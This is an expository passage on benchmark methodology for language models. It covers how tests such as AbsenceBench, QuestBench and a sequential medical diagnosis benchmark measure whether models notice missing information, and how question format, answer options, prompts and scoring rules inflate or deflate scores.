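Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, with an average of 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code, where no model got above 40. GPT-4o averaged 42.0.

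The team also tested three of the models on a version with lines from *Harry Potter* inserted instead of lines deleted. All three scored about 99.5 on poems with inserted lines. On poems with deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2. Part of this difference may come from style, because a line of *Harry Potter* stands out in an old poem, while a deleted line would have sounded like the lines around it.

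Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted text because a gap has no position for their attention mechanism to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". GPT-4.1 mini's score on poems rose to 50.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 87.4. These gains support the explanation but don't settle it, because the markers also revealed where the deletions were, and GPT-4.1 mini still did badly with them.

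AbsenceBench hides very little from the model. In the poetry version, the prompt contains a complete poem and a student's recitation of it, and the model is asked to list any lines the student missed. A short program could find every missing line by comparing the two texts, so the test is of limited interest for models that can write and run code.

In ordinary work, nobody supplies the complete version. The lift log records a monthly inspection on 2 March. If the log continued to the end of April without another inspection, a reader would have to remember that inspections are monthly to notice the omission. Fu and colleagues accept that their test may overestimate how well models would do in such a situation. The test is therefore better for exposing a weakness than for showing that a model can be trusted to notice omissions.

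### Choosing the question to ask

Careful reading can't supply a fact that is missing from the material, so a good reader has to recognise this and ask for it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this ability with problems that have definite right answers.

Their simplest example is about Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? The relationship is

eggs left = eggs at the start − eggs eaten,

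and the only known value is that she ate one. The problem is "underspecified", which means that the known values and relationships don't determine the answer. Learning how many eggs she started with would settle it, so that is the question to ask. Asking how many she ate would be pointless because the problem already gives the number.

QuestBench contains thousands of problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. Some are school mathematics problems, written in words or as equations. Others are logic problems about the traits of an imaginary person called Alice, or planning problems about the quickest way to rearrange blocks. The model picks a question from a list that includes "No questions needed", which is the right choice for some of the planning problems.

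| Model | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.7% | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |

The mathematics scores look much better partly because guessing is easier. Those problems had three or four choices on average, compared with about 38 for logic and 46 for planning.

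Li and colleagues then asked whether the models were unable to solve the problems even with all the facts. They restored the missing fact and counted only the problems that a model solved in at least one complete version. The logic scores barely changed. But because a logic answer is either true or false, a model could often pass this check by luck. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed it on 1,101 of the 1,150 logic problems even though it almost never picked the right question.

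The planning problems provide better evidence because a model is unlikely to guess a whole plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve some of these problems when it had all the facts, but when one fact was missing, it picked the right question to ask for only 53.8% of them.

The models found it even harder to recognise that a fact was missing. In another run, they had to solve each problem or say "not sure" if it lacked a fact. About 42% of the planning problems lacked one, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet said "not sure" on fewer than 5%. Other tests have found a similar reluctance to abstain. Models that were better at detecting a missing fact were only slightly better at identifying which one it was.

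QuestBench gives the model an important cue by listing the possible questions. The model can check whether the answer to each one would help, whereas the manager's model would have to come up with the idea of phoning the supplier on its own.

### Asking without a list

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite mathematics problems to leave out either a necessary fact or the goal. In one original problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute, and the solver must convert that speed to inches per second. The version without the fact states only that a bicycle is travelling, and the solver must find its speed. The version without the goal gives the speed but contains no question.

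Five reasoning models received these problems with two prompts, one containing only the problem and the other adding an instruction to ask for information if necessary. The table shows how often each model asked a question on the problems adapted from MATH-500, a standard collection.

| Model | Fact missing, problem alone | Fact missing, invited to ask | Complete problem, invited to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
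| Grok 3 mini | 34.2% | 55.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.7% | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| o3-mini | 27.4% | 50.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 21.6% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1% | 48.7% | 1.2% |

The invitation raised the rate by 20 to 30 points and caused very few unnecessary questions. On a harder collection, unnecessary questions were more common but still no more than about 8%. Telling small models to look for false premises had made them object to sound questions too, but these models could mostly distinguish incomplete problems from complete ones. Many of them apparently could detect that a fact was missing but didn't ask about it unless invited to. Even when invited, they didn't ask about roughly half of the incomplete problems.

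The gain is somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues counted questions differently in the two conditions. They used DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether a reply to the bare problem contained a question, but used a program to search the other replies for the word "clarification". They also had people check only a sample of the rewritten problems.

A model can also help without asking a question. In one of their examples, a user has a living room six metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy. The width is missing, but a model could say that the user needs ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width. That reply would be useful straight away, but a count of questions would miss it.

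### Ordering tests instead of reading the case

Most real investigations take more than one question, and each answer affects what to ask next. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) created a test of this kind at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In most earlier tests, the model read a complete case and gave a diagnosis. In this test, the model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case, for example, starts with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and whom antimicrobial treatment hasn't helped.

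The model can then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only what a doctor would learn from each request. It turns down vague requests, so the model has to order a particular blood test rather than "blood work". Each visit costs $300 and each test has a realistic price, which discourages ordering everything. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the treatment would be largely the same.

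At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a model ordered a test that wasn't in the published case. This gave the model a clue that the original doctors hadn't thought the test worth doing, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with only eight, and none gave away the diagnosis.

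| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. By itself, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisoning in the hospital from the start, and the patient admitted drinking hand sanitiser when asked about it. The panel's bill was $795.

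These results are good evidence that a strong model can decide what it needs to know. They probably don't depend on memory of the published cases, since models did at least as well on the 56 most recent ones, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The comparison with doctors is less informative, because all 21 were generalists who weren't allowed to consult colleagues, books or the internet, and the journal picks cases that are hard even for specialists.

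Nori and colleagues compared the models with doctors and with each other, but not with the same models reading the complete cases. The scores therefore don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by having to gather the facts itself. They also don't measure how often a model would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because every patient in the test had something seriously wrong. A model that kept ordering tests until it found a disease would be charged for the tests, but it would never be penalized for diagnosing a healthy person.

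The prompt also tells the model from the start to order tests and ask questions until it can make a diagnosis. In the lift log, the manager may not know there is anything to diagnose. Eisner plans a version of EnigmaForge in which a model has a budget for requesting documents, so it would have to discover the problem and obtain the missing facts in the same test.

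## Measuring how much the question format adds to a score

For one model and one set of texts, the format gap is

format gap = *S* − *N*,

where *S* is the model's score when the prompt tells it what to find (the stated-question condition) and *N* is its score when the prompt doesn't (the no-question condition).

The difference between a model's score with a question and its score on a free report means little unless the two conditions are otherwise alike. Both need the same texts, because longer texts or subtler faults in one condition would also change the score. The tester should therefore give the model each text twice, in separate conversations so that the question can't influence the free report. The scoring must also be comparable. If "19 March" counts as a correct answer to a question about the lift log, a free report that points out the problem with the 19 March entry must count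 too.

The chance level must also match, because blind guesses succeed much more often in multiple choice than in free answers. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, allow for this when they compare multiple choice with free answers. If *M* is the multiple-choice score, *F* the free-answer score and *k* the number of options, their measure is

*E* = (*M* − 1/*k*) − *F* × (1 − 1/*k*).

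If a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them, lucky guesses account for 10 points of the 20-point difference, and *E* is the other 10, attributed to help from the options.

Models can also be right by luck in open-ended reports. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) asked models to check medical physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. A checker that did no calculation could catch 37% of the errors while wrongly flagging only 5% of the correct results, presumably because many of the errors were large enough to look wrong.

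### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 texts, and 100 of them contain one fault each. Told what to check, a model answers correctly on 90 of the 100 faulty texts. Untold, it reports 60 of the faults and raises 20 false alarms on the clean texts, at most one per text. If all 60 faults are among the 90, the faulty texts divide like this:

| | Reports the fault untold | Misses it untold |
|---|---|---|
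| Answers correctly when told | 60 | 30 |
| Answers wrongly when told | 0 | 10 |

The format gap is 90 − 60, or 30 points. Of the model's 80 reports, 60 described real faults, so its precision is 75%. It noticed 60, or two thirds, of the 90 faults it could identify when told.

That last figure depends on how many texts the two groups share. If they share only 50, the minimum possible, the model noticed just 56% of what it could answer. Testers therefore have to publish results for each text, not just the two totals. Using the same texts in both conditions also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. With these counts, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, compared with about 11 if each condition had used a different set of 100 faulty texts.

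Unlike the gap, precision depends on how many texts are faulty. If only 1% of texts had a fault, the same model's precision would be 3%. Nusrat worked this out for the weaker models in MedPhysBench and found that if 1% of real calculations were wrong, at most 9% of these models' alarms about a colleague's result would be correct.

MedPhysBench also shows how to measure what a model misses despite having the necessary skill. Nusrat's program used one set of inputs to make up to three items, in which the model does the calculation, checks a colleague's full worksheet, or checks only the colleague's result. One planted error was the omission of a distance correction from the calculation of how long to run a radiation beam. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of 20 of its own calculations, yet accepted at least 16 of 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it all 20 times but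 accepted six of 20 wrong results. The test was small and exploratory, and the prompt asked whether the calculation was right. A model given the worksheet without being asked to check it might have missed more.

### Other explanations for a gap

A model can do worse without a question for reasons other than failing to notice something, such as a vague instruction. "Say what, if anything, needs attention" doesn't specify whether the manager cares about spelling mistakes. To test for this, the tester can add a condition that explains what kinds of findings to report, using the same words for every text and without revealing whether a text contains one.

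*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares three prompts for getting a model to find flaws in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictures. The flaws were a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the second defined the three kinds of flaw, and the third also told the model to look for a missing step.

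| Prompt | False alarms | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Kinds defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at missing steps | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the flaws raised detection of missing steps by 48 points without increasing false alarms, so the model could find many steps that it had overlooked under the generic prompt. But a definition also cues the model to look for particular flaws, and its writers can include only the kinds they have thought of. A tester can check for this by planting some flaws that the definitions don't cover. Whether to correct for a vague prompt depends on what the tester wants to claim. A tester who wants to predict how a model will do at work should keep the prompt vague, because a real manager's instructions may be just as vague.

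The model may also count fewer things as worth reporting than the tester does. When a prompt broadens what counts, the model finds more missing steps but objects to half of the sound explanations (last row of the table). *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports the same trade-off for GPT-OSS 120B with 12 prompts for finding errors in proofs. With a prompt called "Extreme Skeptic", the model missed few errors but rejected more sound proofs, while a more lenient prompt had the opposite effect.

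Detection rates alone therefore can't show that a prompt made a model better at finding faults. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a prompt that stressed verification raised the share of manuscript errors that two models detected from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models may have read more carefully or objected more freely. To separate these explanations, researchers can have the model list every fault it might report, with a confidence rating for each, and compare results with and without the prompt at the same false-alarm rate. If the full list in the worked example contained 85 of the 100 faults, the model had found 25 that it did not report.

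A harder output format can also lower a score, which would matter if the stated question needed a one-word answer and the open task needed a structured list of findings. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on the same problems with and without a required format, such as JSON. Asking for a format was enough to lower the six open-weight models' average scores by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gained slightly on average.

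The remedy is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer to the required format afterwards. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the loss for one model and 87% for another. When measuring a format gap, whoever converts the answer shouldn't see the text, because they might find the fault themselves.

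All-or-nothing scoring can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large one. If a puzzle has eight values and errors are independent, a drop from 98% to 93% accuracy on each value lowers the share of puzzles fully solved by 29 points. Scoring both conditions with partial credit as well shows how much of a gap comes from the scoring rule. In EnigmaForge, GPT-6 Sol gains 14 points without the question, but only about two points on Eisner's partial-credit measure. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash loses 37 points without the question, and 42 with partial credit. The scoring rule may therefore explain much of GPT-6 Sol's gain, but it can't explain DeepSeek's loss.

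Finally, the open task may need longer reasoning, because the model has to work out the question before it can answer it. A model could therefore run out of its reasoning budget in the no-question condition only. To control for this, evaluators can run both conditions at several budgets and see whether the gap closes. Eisner didn't vary the budget, although nearly all the answers arrived before it ran out. Extra reasoning doesn't always help much. In MedPhysBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the distance correction from 19 of its own 20 calculations, and from 14 of 20 at a high reasoning setting.

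Reasoning can also widen the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores by helping a model make more use of the question or the options. Chandak and colleagues saw models try again when their own answer wasn't among the options. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and controlled whether the models could reason before or after seeing the options. When models reasoned before they saw the options and then had to pick one immediately, multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-answer scores. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher on multiple choice than with free answers. This control doesn't work for models that always reason before they reply, since they can't be stopped from reasoning about the options.

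### Scores, rankings and progress

A format gap shows that a score overstates how well a model does the task unaided, but not that the benchmark ranks models wrongly or that progress on it is illusory. Without the format's help, two models change places only if their gaps differ by more than their scores do. For example, a model that scores 90% with a gap of 30 points falls behind one that scores 85% with a gap of 10.

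One study supports the claim that answer options raise scores, but not the claim that they change rankings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots questions about news from the same day. On 850 paired items, the chatbots averaged 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without them. By Raman and colleagues' formula, lucky guesses account for about six points of the difference, leaving about ten. Without options, the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, scored 22 points lower and Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points lower, but the ranking of the six models didn't change.

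Chandak and colleagues did find changes in rank when they removed the options, but many of their models were close in ability. The six chatbots differed widely, and the lowest-scoring ones gained the most from the options, so removing the options widened the gaps between scores without changing the order. Both studies still gave the models the question, so they measured only the part of the gap that comes from the options.

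Recent work has also tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on longer, more open tasks. *AgentVQA* (2026) compares how models rank on ordinary question-answering benchmarks with how they rank on a test of visual skills for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, were 0.67 for MMMU-Pro, 0.59 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 for ChartQA-Pro. A model's rank on these benchmarks therefore partly predicts its rank on the agent test, but not well enough to choose between two similar models. The comparison used only 150 to 250 questions from each benchmark, and the resulting noise probably lowered the correlations.

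Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions in *PACE* by selecting which questions to use. They started with 19 benchmarks of short tasks and picked the items on which models' scores best tracked their scores on four agent benchmarks. They then fitted a formula to predict the agent score from those items. To test it, they left out one of 14 models at a time and predicted its score from the others. The average error was under four points, and the method put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

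Short questions can therefore predict performance on long tasks, even if a benchmark's overall score is a poor guide. But 14 models is a small sample for choosing among tens of thousands of items, and the pattern might not hold for a new kind of model. The agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, also give models explicitly stated tasks, so Song and colleagues' result is evidence that skill carries over from short stated tasks to long ones. It doesn't show whether skill also carries over to tasks that nobody has stated.

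*MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, includes both structured and open-ended questions. Models scored from 0.888 to 0.980 on questions with several correct options and from 0.812 to 0.917 on open-ended ones. The paper reasonably concludes that good structured scores don't guarantee good coaching advice. However, the two ranges are about equally wide and don't by themselves show that the models' ranking changed between formats.

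The claim that progress is illusory is the hardest to defend. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, examined it for an earlier generation of systems. They took 20 methods of building question-answering systems, published between 2016 and 2020, and trained and tested each one separately on a range of benchmarks, 32 in all. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau. If *p* is the share of pairs of methods that both benchmarks put in the same order, then, ignoring ties,

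tau = 2*p* − 1.

Tau was between 0.69 and 0.94 for the benchmarks with questions written by people. For SQuAD and Natural Questions it was 0.84, which means the two ranked 92% of pairs of methods in the same order, even though SQuAD's question writers had seen the answer and the Google users behind Natural Questions hadn't. Methods that did better with the stronger cues generally did better with the weaker ones too.

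Benchmarks can rank systems similarly without measuring understanding. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from passages of 150 random words. Each question was a scrambled copy of a few neighbouring words with one missing, so a system could answer by rough word matching. Methods that didn't start from a model already trained on large amounts of text ranked much the same on this nonsense benchmark as on SQuAD, so some of their progress on SQuAD may have been progress in matching words. The agreement disappeared for newer methods that started from a trained model, so their gains must have come from something else. The bAbI tasks agreed poorly with the other benchmarks because most methods either solved them almost perfectly or scored near chance.

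All of these benchmarks stated their questions, so their results don't show whether models also got better at noticing things without being asked. A direct test would measure the format gap, the difference between scores with and without the question, for successive models. Suppose an older model scores 70% with the question and 40% without, and a newer one scores 90% and 60%. The scores with the question overstate what both models can do unaided, but the newer model is 20 points better in both conditions. If it still scored 40% without the question, the improvement wouldn't extend to the unaided task.

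The multiple-choice format can also hide progress, because a benchmark can't measure further improvement once models score close to 100%. Chandak and colleagues observed that benchmarks which look nearly solved in multiple-choice form leave plenty of room for improvement when models have to write their own answers.

### Question answering as a format

Defenders of question answering can object that critics treat it as a single skill. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that it is a way of posing problems, which can be as different as "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether question-answering benchmarks in general overstate understanding, because the answer depends on what each one contains, as it does with written exams.

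One proposed test of whether a task needs questions is whether a number could replace each question without changing the task. If a benchmark asks "What's the sentiment?" about every sentence, the number 1 would work just as well, and a system never has to understand the question. "When was this person born?" could be replaced with a number and the person's name. Numbers can't replace a set of varied questions about a passage, because a system has to work out what each question means.

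Gardner and colleagues see three good uses for the question format: answering questions that people really have, probing how well a system understands a text, and sometimes transferring what a system has learned from one task to another. For probing, they prefer questions to summaries because a tester can ask about many aspects of one text and grade the answers more easily. They concede that restricted answer types, such as spans, can introduce shortcuts.

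This defence limits the critics' first two premises, that a question implies an answer and that its wording gives information away, to particular questions. A benchmark builder can write questions that give away much less, such as "Say what, if anything, needs attention", which is an instruction but still a question in effect. The critics' premise about real uses also has a limit, because people who want information do come with questions. But the defence doesn't show that most uses are like that, and it doesn't address the premise that skill with help doesn't guarantee skill without it.

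The number test is also useful to the critics. In a good no-question condition, every text comes with the same instruction, so the number 1 could replace it, and the instruction can't point to anything in a particular text. A shared instruction can still reveal what kind of fault to look for, as "Find the contradiction" does. The tester therefore has to mix different kinds of fault with clean texts and use one instruction that covers them all.

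### When the format understates ability

A benchmark can also score a model below its real ability. Raman and colleagues acknowledge evidence that multiple choice sometimes lowers scores, although they studied only how it raises them. In the main news test by Suzgun and colleagues, 137 of the chatbots' 1,497 errors were replies that contained the right information in a form the scoring program couldn't read. This lowered the chatbots' scores by about one point on average. Open-weight models that have to answer in JSON can lose more.

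Mistakes in the answer key distort the scores of the best models most. In MedPhysBench, the program marked only nine calculation answers from the four best models wrong. Four of those nine followed the published standard for radiation shielding on points that Nusrat's items had misstated or left open, so almost half of the apparent errors were faults in the test.

A narrow question can also stop a model from mentioning things it otherwise would, as it did with the dangerous findings in Shin's radiology texts. Shin repeated the experiment with 36 driving scenarios and found a weaker effect, perhaps because the hazards were more obvious. Stating a question can therefore produce a negative format gap if the tester scores everything important that a model reports.

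Even when a model mentions something extra, the scoring may not reward it. Asked when the mechanic fitted the new brake linings, one model might reply "12 March" and another "12 March, but the supplier said a week later that the linings hadn't shipped". Exact match gives the first reply full marks and the second zero.
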